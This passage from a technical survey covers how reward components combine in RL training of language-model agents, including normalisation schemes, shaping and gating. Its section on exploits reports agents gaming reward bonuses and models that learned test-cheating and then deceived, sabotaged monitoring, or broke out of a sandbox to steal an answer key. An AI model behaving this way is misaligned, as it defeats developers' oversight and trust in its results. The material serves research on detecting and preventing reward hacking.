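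A fixed baseline does not adjust in this way. In the example, the mean reward with the bonus is 0.55. If the agent learns to write well-formed calls every time, the mean rises to at least 0.70, and keeping the baseline at 0.55 adds a push to imitate everything in the data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* is sensitive to offsets because it treats positive and negative rewards differently. With rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure, a format bonus of 0.5 halves the weight of a well-formed failure. A bonus above 1 makes the failure's reward positive, so the method imitates the failure at full weight, however unlikely the agent has become to produce it.

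### Coefficient and influence

A component's influence depends on how much it varies and on how it varies with the others. One measure is its share of the variance of the total reward $R=\sum_k c_kR_k$:

$$s_k=\frac{c_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_k,R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

These shares add up to 1. One round of linear reweighting raises the expected total by $\mathrm{Var}(R)/\mathbb{E}[R]$, and $s_k$ is the fraction of that rise that comes from component $k$. This follows from the covariance identity that Yi and Song used to explain unintended behaviours.

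In the example, the outcome has a variance of 0.16, the bonus has a variance of 0.0525, and the covariance between them is −0.02. The variance of the total is therefore 0.1725. The outcome's share is (0.16 − 0.02)/0.1725, or 81%, and the bonus's share is 19%. Shares based only on the coefficients of 1 and 0.5 would be 67% and 33%.

A share can be negative. With a bonus of 0.1 for well-formed calls instead of 0.5, one round of linear reweighting lowers their proportion from 0.70 to 0.63. Malformed attempts succeed more often in these data, and a bonus of 0.1 is too small to offset that. The proportion stays the same when the bonus equals the absolute value of the covariance between success and well-formed calls divided by the variance of well-formed calls, which is 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19. Developers can calculate this break-even bonus from their logs before training.

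A component with a large scale can dominate the total. Hu, Jing and colleagues give an example with three components in which one component's variance makes up 91% of the total's variance, or 93% when its covariances with the other two are included.

### When every attempt fails

These shares describe the data as a whole, but group-based methods compare attempts within each group, where the shares can be very different. Consider a group of four failures, C, C, C and D. The outcome is the same for all of them, so format accounts for all the variance. With a bonus of 0.5, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.217, so GRPO's advantages are

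$$\text{C: }\frac{0.5-0.375}{0.217}=+0.58,\qquad \text{D: }\frac{0-0.375}{0.217}=-1.73.$$

With a bonus of 0.01, the standard deviation and the distances from the mean are both 50 times smaller, so the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the coefficient. The model learns to reproduce C, which failed, as strongly as if the developer had set the format bonus 50 times higher.

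In the example, 28% of groups of four contain no success but contain both well-formed and malformed failures. If the agent solves the task only 2% of the time, with the same mix of failures, this share rises to 63%, and only 8% of groups contain a success. Most of the training signal on hard tasks can therefore concern format, whatever the format coefficient is.

Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation preserves the effect of the bonus's size. With a bonus of 0.5, the advantages are +0.125 for well-formed failures and −0.375 for malformed calls. With a bonus of 0.01, they are +0.0025 and −0.0075. A well-formed failure still has a positive weight, though, and this can happen even when some attempts succeed. With a bonus of 0.5, its reward exceeds the mean whenever the success rate is less than half the rate of malformed calls.

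### Normalising each component separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) describes a related problem, in which different combinations of rewards produce the same advantages. With two attempts and two components that are each 0 or 1, each attempt's total is 0, 1 or 2. Totals of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all give GRPO advantages of −1 and +1. If one attempt earns neither reward, the other therefore gets the same credit whether it earns one reward or both.

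Their method, GDPO, standardises each component within the group before adding them:

$$A_i=\sum_k c_k\,\frac{R_{k,i}-\bar R_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

It then standardises these sums over the whole batch, so that adding more components does not make the updates larger. Before this last step, totals of 0 and 1 still give −1 and +1, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −2 and +2. (Liu and colleagues use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which makes these figures 0.71 and 1.41.)

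GDPO can produce far more distinct sets of advantages than GRPO, whether or not GRPO divides by the standard deviation. More distinctions are not necessarily better, because if the developer really wants to maximise the sum, two attempts with the same total are equally good and should have the same advantage.

Liu and colleagues also state incorrectly that GDPO gives nonzero advantages when three attempts score 1, 1 and 0 on one component and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives no signal. With equal coefficients, GDPO gives none either, because each component's standardised scores are the negative of the other's and cancel when added.

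### GDPO's results

The test closest to agent training used a tool-calling dataset, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps with four attempts per question, and repeated each run five times. The table gives average accuracy and the share of correctly formatted outputs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, in percent.

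| Method | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B format | 3B accuracy | 3B format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9 | 4.7 | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| GRPO without division | 29.3 | 0 | – | – |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 | 40.9 | 82.2 |

In the third row, the smaller model did not learn the format at all without division by the standard deviation. Correctness spans six points and format only one, so format has little influence on the plain sum. But when correctness is equal within a group, as in the all-failure group, dividing by the standard deviation gives format its full effect. The same division that inflates a tiny bonus may therefore also help the model learn the format when the format coefficient is too small.

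On mathematics problems, models were rewarded for a correct answer and for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while accuracy dipped. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy then recovered further under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

On AIME, both methods lowered the accuracy of all three models tested, though GDPO lowered it less. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and to 53.1% with GDPO. Its share of overlong responses fell from 85.6% to 2.1% with GRPO and to 0.2% with GDPO. On a set of olympiad problems, both methods slightly raised the accuracy of all three models.

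Liu and colleagues also reduced the length reward's coefficient. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong responses, and the effect became clear only at 0.25. One reason under GRPO may be that the coefficient cancels when a group's answers are all wrong or all right. It does not cancel under GDPO, so something else must also contribute. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the length limit being much easier to learn than correctness.

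On programming tasks with two rewards, GDPO raised the share of test cases passed by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points over GRPO. With a third reward for programs that run without errors, the two methods' pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and met the length limit more often.

Other groups have found smaller gains. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested tool calling and found that GDPO beat GRPO by 1.3 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model but trailed it by 0.7 points with a 3-billion-parameter one. On programming, Hu, Jing and colleagues found the two methods within 0.2 points of each other at three model sizes, with GDPO 1.6 points ahead at a fourth. The method has nevertheless spread quickly. *Video-FLAIR* and *Decomposer* use it, as does the search agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), and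 Zhu, Su and Liu proposed the same separate normalisation for image classification.

### What separate normalisation changes

Dividing each component by its own standard deviation changes the objective that the developer declared. A format bonus with coefficient $c_f$ is now worth

$$\frac{c_f\,\sigma_o}{c_o\,\sigma_f}$$

successes, where $\sigma_o$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of outcome and format. In the example this is 0.44 instead of 0.5, a small change. But the value depends on the task and shifts during training. As the agent masters the format, $\sigma_f$ shrinks, so each remaining format error costs more.

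Normalizing each reward component within a group before adding them can reverse the intended order of attempts. Suppose eight of 16 attempts succeed, and one of the successes is the only malformed attempt. With coefficients of 1 for outcome and 0.5 for format, the malformed success has an advantage of −0.94, and each well-formed failure has −0.87. Training therefore discourages the malformed success more strongly, even though its declared reward is 1 and each well-formed failure's is 0.5.

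The resulting objective is at least well defined when the components are 0 or 1. The previous section showed that GRPO, in large groups of fresh attempts, follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ for a task with success rate $p$. GDPO follows the gradient of the weighted sum

$$\sum_k c_k\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the rate at which attempts earn component $k$. A developer might reasonably prefer this to the plain sum, but it is a different goal.

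Separate normalisation can also amplify noise. In an example from He and colleagues, one component has nearly stopped improving and varies by only 0.05 at random. Standardising turns these variations into scores of ±1.41, comparable to a real difference in another component. Suppose one attempt in four makes real progress on the second component and scores +1.73 there, but noise gives it −1.41 on the first. Its total is +0.32. An attempt with no progress (−0.58) but lucky noise (+1.41) totals +0.83 and ranks above it. This problem mainly affects graded components, because a judge rarely gives every attempt exactly the same score, whereas an exact format check stops contributing once every attempt passes it.

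Penalties shared by several components cause a further distortion. *Decomposer* gives a program that fails to run the same penalty in place of both its scores. If the penalty is −1 and the other three programs in the group score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for matching the music, the failed program shrinks the gap between the standardised scores of the best and worst of those three from 2.45 to 0.27.

GDPO by itself does not solve the all-failure group either. The outcome is constant in that group and contributes nothing, while format again gives +0.58 to C and −1.73 to D. Applying the coefficient of 0.5 after normalisation, as in the formula above, reduces these to +0.29 and −0.87 before the batch step. But if the developer builds the coefficient into the component, by scoring format as 0 or 0.01, normalisation removes it. *Video-FLAIR* gives a weight for each of its seven components, but its published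 formula for the advantage standardises and adds the components without those weights. If the training code follows the formula, changing a weight would not change the advantages.

GDPO has the same tipping point as GRPO when trained on old data. Each component's standardised scores sum to zero within a group, so the combined advantages do too, and probability can move away from all the recorded attempts. The GDPO experiments used nearly fresh data, so they don't test this.

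### Weighting components by their spread

Stage-aware weighting (SAW) is meant to give less weight to components that have stopped providing useful information. He et al. observed that components improve at different times. In their tool-calling runs with GRPO, correctness levelled off after 25–30 steps, which is when format began to improve quickly. This contradicts the usual assumption that agents learn format first.

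At each step, SAW weights each component in proportion to its coefficient of variation over the batch (its standard deviation divided by its mean). In the four-trajectory example, the coefficient of variation is 2.0 for the outcome and 0.65 for format, so the outcome gets 75% of the weight. SAW can apply these weights to the raw rewards, before GRPO, or to GDPO's separately standardised scores.

For a component that is 0 or 1, the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so SAW gives more weight to components the agent rarely achieves. This shifts effort towards unsolved parts of the task, but it also overrides the developer's priorities. He and colleagues let developers multiply SAW's weights by fixed coefficients. With coefficients of 1 for outcome and 0.5 for format, a well-formed call in the example is worth only 0.16 successes. That is below the break-even value of 0.19, so training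 would at first make well-formed calls rarer.

Adding SAW helped in every comparison, but usually by less than a point:

| Method | Tool calling, 1.5B (%) | Tool calling, 3B (%) | Summaries, 1.5B (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.6 | 36.3 | 18.2 |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 |
| GDPO | 33.8 | 35.6 | 18.8 |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.0 | 36.6 | 19.1 |

He and colleagues averaged these scores over four evaluations, so the averages do not show how much the results would vary between training runs. The same judge provided both the rewards and the test scores for the summaries. SAW added less than 3% to the time per step, while a rival method that calculates a separate gradient for each component added 159–189%.

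He and colleagues also point out that the weights depend on where a component's scale starts. A grader whose scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1 has a coefficient of variation of 0.5. Adding 1 to every score lowers the coefficient to 0.33, although the differences between scores stay the same. With SAW, a constant offset therefore affects training even under methods that subtract the mean, which would otherwise cancel it.

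### Dividing by correlations

CorrGRPO changes only the denominator of GRPO's advantage. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, so a component with a large scale dominates GRPO's denominator. Hu, Jing and colleagues replace each covariance with the corresponding correlation $\rho_{kl}$, which has no scale:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_l\rho_{kl}}+\epsilon},$$

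where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The sum includes each component's correlation with itself, which is 1, and leaves out components that do not vary within the group.

Because the numerator stays the same, the declared coefficients still determine how attempts compare within a group. The method changes only how much each group counts. It also handles the all-failure group better than GRPO or GDPO. Only format varies in that group, so the denominator is 1. The advantages are +0.125 and −0.375 with a format bonus of 0.5, and 50 times smaller with a bonus of 0.01.

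The formula has a weakness when components conflict. Consider a group of one malformed success and three well-formed failures. Outcome and format are then perfectly opposed, with a correlation of −1, so the correlations sum to zero and only ε remains in the denominator. The success's total is still 0.375 above the mean, so its advantage becomes enormous unless the training code limits it. In the example, 11% of groups of four contain only malformed successes and well-formed failures, with at least one of each. (With equal coefficients the totals would also be equal, and the advantages would be zero.)

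Hu, Jing and colleagues tested the method on programming with four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was between 0.8 and 4.2 points higher than with GRPO. The largest model passed all the tests on 24.1% of LeetCode problems, compared with 15.8% with GRPO and 16.2% with GDPO, but fewer of its programs ran without errors than with either GRPO or GDPO.

They also trained agents to complete tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. The reward gave 1 point for completing the task and 1 for resisting the attack. On Agent Security Bench, which they did not use for training, three models improved on a score that combines both goals, from 14.9% to 18.1%, from 31.4% to 47.9% and from 57.4% to 58.6%. On held-out tasks from the training environment, the score rose for two models and fell slightly for the third.

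It is unclear how much of this comes from the correlations. With two components, the denominator is at most about 2, so CorrGRPO resembles GRPO without the division, except when the components strongly conflict. The main experiments do not include that simpler method.

### Do larger coefficients help?

The obvious way to improve a component that is doing badly is to raise its coefficient. This can only increase the component's correlation with the total, so on the first update, a policy that could represent any distribution would improve the component at least as much as it would have with the old coefficient.

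Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens over a full training run. Their models turn written descriptions into business process diagrams. Automated checks score each diagram from 0 to 1 on three qualities: syntax (whether it follows the notation's rules), readability, and fidelity to a reference diagram. The reward is a weighted average of the three scores, or −1 if the diagram is invalid. Rombach and colleagues compared equal weights with versions that gave one quality three times the weight of each of the other two.

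The table shows the score for each quality with equal weights and with extra weight on that quality. Only some of the models had learned the task from examples before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Syntax | Readability | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned first | 0.926 → 0.662 | 0.934 → 0.813 | 0.594 → 0.564 |
| Qwen 14B, fine-tuned first | 0.888 → 0.881 | 0.923 → 0.946 | 0.567 → 0.548 |
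| Llama 8B, not fine-tuned | 0.664 → 0.769 | 0.885 → 0.929 | 0.546 → 0.588 |
| Qwen 14B, not fine-tuned | 0.875 → 0.898 | 0.920 → 0.938 | 0.601 → 0.594 |

For the fine-tuned models, giving one quality extra weight failed to improve that quality in five of six cases, and Llama's syntax score collapsed. Rombach and colleagues conclude that equal weights are the safest default. They suggest that when one quality dominates the reward but varies little across the sampled diagrams, the training signal becomes mostly noise. They also note that all three qualities depend on the same diagram, so optimizing for one can damage the structure the others depend on.

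In the lower half of the table, by contrast, giving a quality extra weight improved that quality in five of six cases. Random differences between runs may explain much of the pattern in both halves. Rombach and colleagues trained each version once, including two separate implementations of the equal-weight reward that are mathematically identical. These two scored 0.926 and 0.869 on syntax with the fine-tuned Llama model, and 0.664 and 0.839 with the Llama model that was not fine-tuned. The second gap is larger than any improvement in the table.

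The scores also cover only valid diagrams, and some versions produced few. The fine-tuned Llama model with extra weight on fidelity produced 38 valid diagrams from 105 descriptions, compared with 102 for equal weights. The study shows that a larger coefficient does not reliably improve the component it weights, but not that equal weights are better.

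## When agents exploit a component, and how to combine components more safely

An agent can earn points for a component in a way the developer never intended, raising the total reward without doing the task. The previous section didn't consider this problem because it assumed that each component fairly measures something the developer wants.

### Cases where the reward rose and the task failed

The simplest case is reward flooding, in which small repeatable bonuses add up to more than the reward for finishing. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write reward functions for agents in small grid worlds. In one task, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. If the reward for finishing is 1, fifty steps forward earn as much. The agent learned to walk in circles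 and completed the task about 5% of the time.

Those agents were small networks, but the same thing happens to language models. In *Learning to Present* (2026), an agent that makes slide decks earned 0.01 for each successful tool call, and its tool for reviewing the deck always returned success. By checkpoint 1,000, the agent called that tool on all 35 turns and produced no slides. The logged reward rose from −0.24 to about −0.1 as the agent collapsed into this behavior. The paper also attributes the collapse to the lack of a KL penalty.

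Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such failures in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for a response under 200 tokens. The two goals are compatible, since short correct solutions exist. Yet the models' responses shrank to about nine tokens, just a guess in the answer template. The 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 13.8% of problems within four attempts, compared with 48.1% after training on correctness alone. On programming tasks with a bonus for running in under 3 milliseconds, 98% of its programs exited immediately, and it solved none of the problems.

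Learned rewards have similar weaknesses. *RLAR* (2026) reports that three models trained with different reward models scored zero on GSM8K because they put every answer in the format another dataset required. Responses were 30% longer after training with GPT-5 as the judge than after training that included rule-based rewards. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls the exploits it studies in research agents "tool-call hacking".

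A high total score can be misleading even when the agent exploits nothing. *CompoWorld* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent on office tasks that span several services, such as a calendar, a mailbox and a forum. On AutomationBench, a set of business workflows, the agent's average score with partial credit was 72.7%, but it fully completed only 32.3% of tasks. Occasional failures on individual requirements can produce such a gap. If a task has ten independent requirements and the agent meets each one 90% of the time, its average score is 90%, but it meets all ten only 35% of the time. For example, an agent that updates a customer's record but forgets to notify the customer as required still gets most of the points.

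### Why the easier component wins

Li and colleagues explain their results with a simple mathematical model. An agent can either work on the task, which succeeds with probability $\rho$ and earns 1 if it does, or exploit a bonus, which always earns $c$. The exploit has the higher expected reward whenever $c>\rho$. With equal coefficients ($c=1$), this holds unless the agent is certain to solve the task.

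The theorem covers any rule that treats two pass/fail components alike and gives more reward for satisfying one than neither. It still applies if some attempts satisfy both. Under GRPO's average update, the policy converges to the exploit from any starting point, even if it mostly worked on the task at first.

Lowering $c$ should make the exploit worthwhile on fewer tasks, since a bonus of 0.1 favours it only where the success rate is below 10%. But most groups on those tasks contain no success, and in those groups GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels $c$, as the previous section showed. Li and colleagues tried five coefficients with a bonus that the 1.7-billion-parameter model could earn by giving a negative answer. Smaller coefficients delayed the collapse into negative answers, but almost all answers were negative by the end of every run.

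### From exploits to other misbehaviour

Learning to exploit one task may change a model's behaviour on others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding environments with exploitable tests. According to Rogero's summary in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), models that learned to cheat also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

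Inoculation prompting worked best. This means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still cheats, but this no longer spreads to other behaviour. One explanation is that the model is then following instructions instead of learning to defy them.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both findings with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) ran another reproduction at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. According to Jose and Stastny, that reproduction showed no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

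The spread may also be narrower than the first study suggests. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments they knew to be exploitable. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, which it never did before this training. But it appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader or no harmful route to a high score. Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation or research sabotage.

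The rewards exploited in these studies were mostly checks of task success. The studies therefore show that models can also exploit the outcome reward, which developers usually treat as the trustworthy component, but not that collecting a format bonus makes a model deceptive.

### What changes with old data

An agent trained on fresh samples can stumble on an exploit, receive a high reward and repeat it. Weighted imitation of a fixed log doesn't search for exploits in this way. Its target policy is μ times the weight, so a trajectory that μ never produced has a target probability of zero, whatever reward it would have received. Objectives with negative weights can move probability to unrecorded behaviour, but nothing in the log steers that probability towards an exploit.

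If the exploit is in the log, however, training amplifies it. Suppose 2% of attempts in the four-trajectory example fail the task but repeat a harmless status call a hundred times, earning 0.02 per call for a total of 2. The other 98% keep their original proportions and outcome rewards.

| Weight | Looping attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (the log itself) | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| $R$ | 0.17 | 0.83 |
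| $\exp(R)$, β = 1 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| $\exp(5R)$, β = 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

With sharp exponential weights, a behaviour that appears in one attempt in fifty grows to almost all attempts. Linear weights limit this growth in the first round, but only because the log is fixed. If each new policy generates the next batch, the ratio of loops to successes doubles every round, and loops make up 62% of attempts after four rounds and 96% after eight. Fresh sampling solved the format-bonus problem in the previous section because the highest-reward trajectory there was also the one the developer wanted.

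Filtering by success doesn't remove exploits that pass the success check. Rogero describes an audit in which the software company Cursor examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful repairs as cases where the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Fine-tuning a smaller model on those successes would mostly teach it to look for the answer.

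One advantage of old data is that developers can inspect them and remove exploits before training. Developers can also add inoculation prompts to the recorded histories that contain exploits, since, as Jose and Stastny note, researchers first developed these prompts for supervised fine-tuning. Jose and Stastny also cite evidence that training on demonstrations of reward hacking can cause wider misbehaviour, so imitation is not automatically safer than reinforcement learning.

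### Checking the weights before training

The covariance identity from the section on advantage-weighted regression (a behaviour's frequency changes by its covariance with the weight, divided by the average weight) gives a cheap test. For the format bonus of 0.5 with linear weights, the average weight is 0.55, so

$$\text{success: }\frac{0.14}{0.55}=+0.25,\qquad\text{well-formed calls: }\frac{0.065}{0.55}=+0.12.$$

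Both figures rise, but the outcome reward alone would have raised success by 80 points instead of 25, and with the bonus, 55% of the total weight goes to failures. A useful check therefore compares the composite with the outcome reward alone and reports how much weight goes to failures.

The check should use the exact weights that training will use. In the looping example, linear weights raise the success rate by 63 points, while exponential weights at β = 0.2 lower it by 13. The developer should also check each task separately, because easy tasks can hide a problem in hard ones. The check should cover the full log, because a random sample of 500 attempts has a 61% chance of missing an exploit that occurs once in a thousand.

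The check covers only behaviours that someone thought to measure, and it relies on the success label being correct. If the agent fooled the tests, the covariance with "success" will be positive even though the agent didn't complete the task. Reading the most heavily weighted attempts, particularly the failures, is a simple way to find behaviours nobody listed.

Wang and colleagues use a cruder rule during training, which raises a warning when the average shaped reward exceeds 0.5 and the success rate is below 0.2. The four-trajectory example with its format bonus has an average reward of 0.55 and a success rate of exactly 0.20, so it triggers no warning, but a slight drop in the success rate would trigger one. The rule also gives false alarms. On one grid-world task, removing it raised the success rate from 71% to 100%, apparently because it had prompted needless changes to working rewards,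 though that comparison used only three runs per version.

Finding exploits that are missing from the log requires new attempts. Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each component alone for 300 updates. They then sample text from each copy and measure how unlikely it is under the original model, using the KL divergence per token. A component that rewards bizarre behaviour should move its copy further from the original. In every setting they tried, the copy trained on the bonus moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as the copy trained on correctness. The smallest shift identifies the component that is hardest to exploit, but they caution that a small shift does not prove that a component measures what the developer wants.

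### Potential-based shaping

A classic way to pay for progress without inviting loops dates from 1999, when Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential-based shaping. The developer assigns each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as the share of subtasks completed so far. Each step then earns the change in potential. With a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less, the bonus is

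$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that adding the bonus does not change which policies are optimal, however poor the potential is. In tasks that end, this requires every final state to have a potential of zero.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting. The intermediate potentials cancel, and the whole episode's bonus is

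$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

An agent that returns to an earlier state gains no net bonus, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this property "loop immunity". All attempts at a task start from the same state, so they all receive the same total bonus.

In methods that weight whole trajectories, subtracting the group mean removes the constant, so the shaping has no effect. Linear weights keep the constant, which can do harm. If $\Phi$ is minus the number of remaining steps and starts at −1, the shaping adds 1 to every reward, which cut the target's success rate from 1 to 0.33 in an earlier section. If $\Phi$ starts at 0.5, the shaping subtracts 0.5 from every reward, and there is no target policy. Subtracting a batch mean doesn't remove the constant either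 when tasks start from different potentials.

Shaping can therefore help only if each step gets its own weight. It then resembles a critic. If $\Phi$ is the behaviour policy's expected reward from each state, the bonus for an intermediate step equals the change in the critic's prediction, which the section on long tasks used as an advantage.

Developers easily lose the guarantee in practice:

- *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) applies shaping to complete responses with a starting potential of zero and keeps the final potential. The total then equals the final response's bonus, which varies between responses, so the result for zero final potential does not cover it.
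- *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that well-known systems in which language models write dense rewards do not use the potential form, so bad output from the model can change the optimal policy.
- *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method for converting arbitrary bonuses into potentials that later work showed could also change the optimal policy. The authors of that later work proposed shrinking the bonus to nothing by the end of training instead.

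Even a correct potential may not speed up learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the benefit depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the task's rewards. Shaping also doesn't change which policies are optimal, so a developer who wants brief answers for their own sake needs a component that does.

### Paying bonuses only for success

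Gating pays the secondary components only when the task succeeds. Li and colleagues use the reward

$$R=R_{\text{outcome}}\cdot\frac{1+\lambda R_{\text{bonus}}}{1+\lambda}.$$

With λ = 1, a failure gets a reward of 0 whatever else it does, a success without the bonus gets 0.5, and a success with it gets 1. The table compares three ways of combining outcome and format in the four-trajectory example. The gated version gives a successful trajectory 1, plus 0.5 if its calls are well-formed.

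| Combination | Success, linear | Well-formed, linear | Success, β = 0.2 | Well-formed, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Gated bonus | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 1 only if both hold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Gating works especially well with linear weights because the common well-formed failure, C, drops out of the target. It also fixes the problem with the previous section's group of four failures, where all the signal came from format, because every attempt in that group now earns 0.

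The last row looks best under linear weights, but it relies on the log containing enough trajectories like A, and it treats a malformed success as a complete failure. The second problem was serious in Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments. The next table shows the percentage of problems their models solved within four attempts. One setting gave a bonus for brevity, and the other gave a bonus for negative answers, which are correct for only about 5% of problems.

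| Combination | Brief, 1.7B | Brief, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.0 | 7.6 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| Equal sum | 13.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 bonus | 20.2 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 61.6 |
| 1 only if both hold | 14.2 | 21.9 | 38.7 | 5.1 |
| Learned multiplier | 14.0 | 22.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Each component normalised | 15.1 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
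| Gated bonus | 45.3 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 |

Requiring responses to be both correct and short failed because long correct solutions earned nothing, while short guesses were occasionally right and earned the reward. The gated reward kept most of the accuracy of correctness-only training and shortened responses by 33% and 44%. On programming tasks, it scored within a point of correctness-only training or higher. These experiments used single-turn problems, fresh data and artificial bonuses, so the results may not carry over to long agent tasks or old logs.

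The theorem for gating holds for any positive λ, but it assumes that working on the task produces short correct answers at least as often as guessing does. Without that assumption, a large λ can lead the model to guess again. The smaller model got about 31% of problems right per attempt after correctness-only training, and its bare guesses were right about 12% of the time. If all its worked solutions were long, their average reward would be 0.31/(1 + λ), compared with 0.12 for guessing, so guessing would get more reward once λ exceeded about 1.6.

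Gating also gives no signal on tasks that the agent never solves, and it relies entirely on the success check. An agent that can fool the tests collects both the outcome reward and the bonuses.

### Constraints and saturating functions

A constraint states how much of a component is enough. The developer sets a minimum, say 80% well-formed calls, and maximises success subject to it. Training adjusts the component's coefficient, or multiplier, as it goes:

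$$m\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;m+\eta\,(0.8-\text{current rate})\big).$$

The multiplier grows while the agent misses the minimum and shrinks once the agent exceeds it, and η sets the speed. This avoids rewarding more format than the developer wants. But the multiplier is still a coefficient in a sum, so the problems with coefficients remain. In the table above, the version with a learned multiplier did about as badly as the equal sum. The agent can also meet the minimum in whatever way is easiest, including through an exploit.

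When training on a fixed log, the developer can compute the current rate of well-formed calls under the target policy. The rate in the log itself is always 0.7, below the minimum of 0.8, so a multiplier based on it would grow forever. With linear weights in the example, a multiplier of 0.43 meets the minimum, but the success rate is only 0.49, even though a policy that always chose A would satisfy the constraint and never fail. Exponential weights at β = 0.2 meet the minimum with a multiplier of 0.27 and a success rate of 0.97.

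Saturating functions limit how much any component can contribute. The simplest is a cap. If status calls in the looping example could earn at most 0.1 in total, loops would make up 1% of the linear target instead of 17%. *Learning to Present* similarly recommends a penalty or diminishing returns for tools that report information without changing anything.

A smoother version adds up the logarithms of sigmoids, $\sum_k\log\sigma(z_k)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $z_k$ is the component's score relative to a reference level. Far above the reference, extra points are worth almost nothing. Far below it, each lost point costs about one. With exponential weights, the sum turns into a product,

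$$\exp\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_k\log\sigma(z_k)\Big)=\prod_k\sigma(z_k)^{1/\beta},$$

so an attempt needs a reasonable score on every component to get a high weight. Linear weights cannot use this reward directly because it is always negative.

Saturation doesn't help much with pass/fail components, since these already have only two values. If a pass scores 2 and a fail scores −2, an attempt that only solves the task and one that only earns the bonus both total −2.25. Because the rule treats the two components alike, the theorem by Li and colleagues applies, and training should favor the easier one. They mention this kind of combination but did not test it.

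### Giving more weight to unmet requirements

*CompoWorld* addresses the gap between partial credit and full completion by changing the weights within each group. If a share $p_j$ of the attempts meets requirement $j$, and $b_{ij}$ is 1 when attempt $i$ meets it and 0 otherwise, then

$$w_j=0.01+(1-p_j),\qquad R_i=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,b_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Suppose a group of eight attempts is made at a task with four requirements. All eight meet the first two, six meet the third and one meets the fourth. An attempt that misses only the fourth requirement scores 0.24, and one that misses only the third scores 0.78. If the requirements had equal weights, both would score 0.75.

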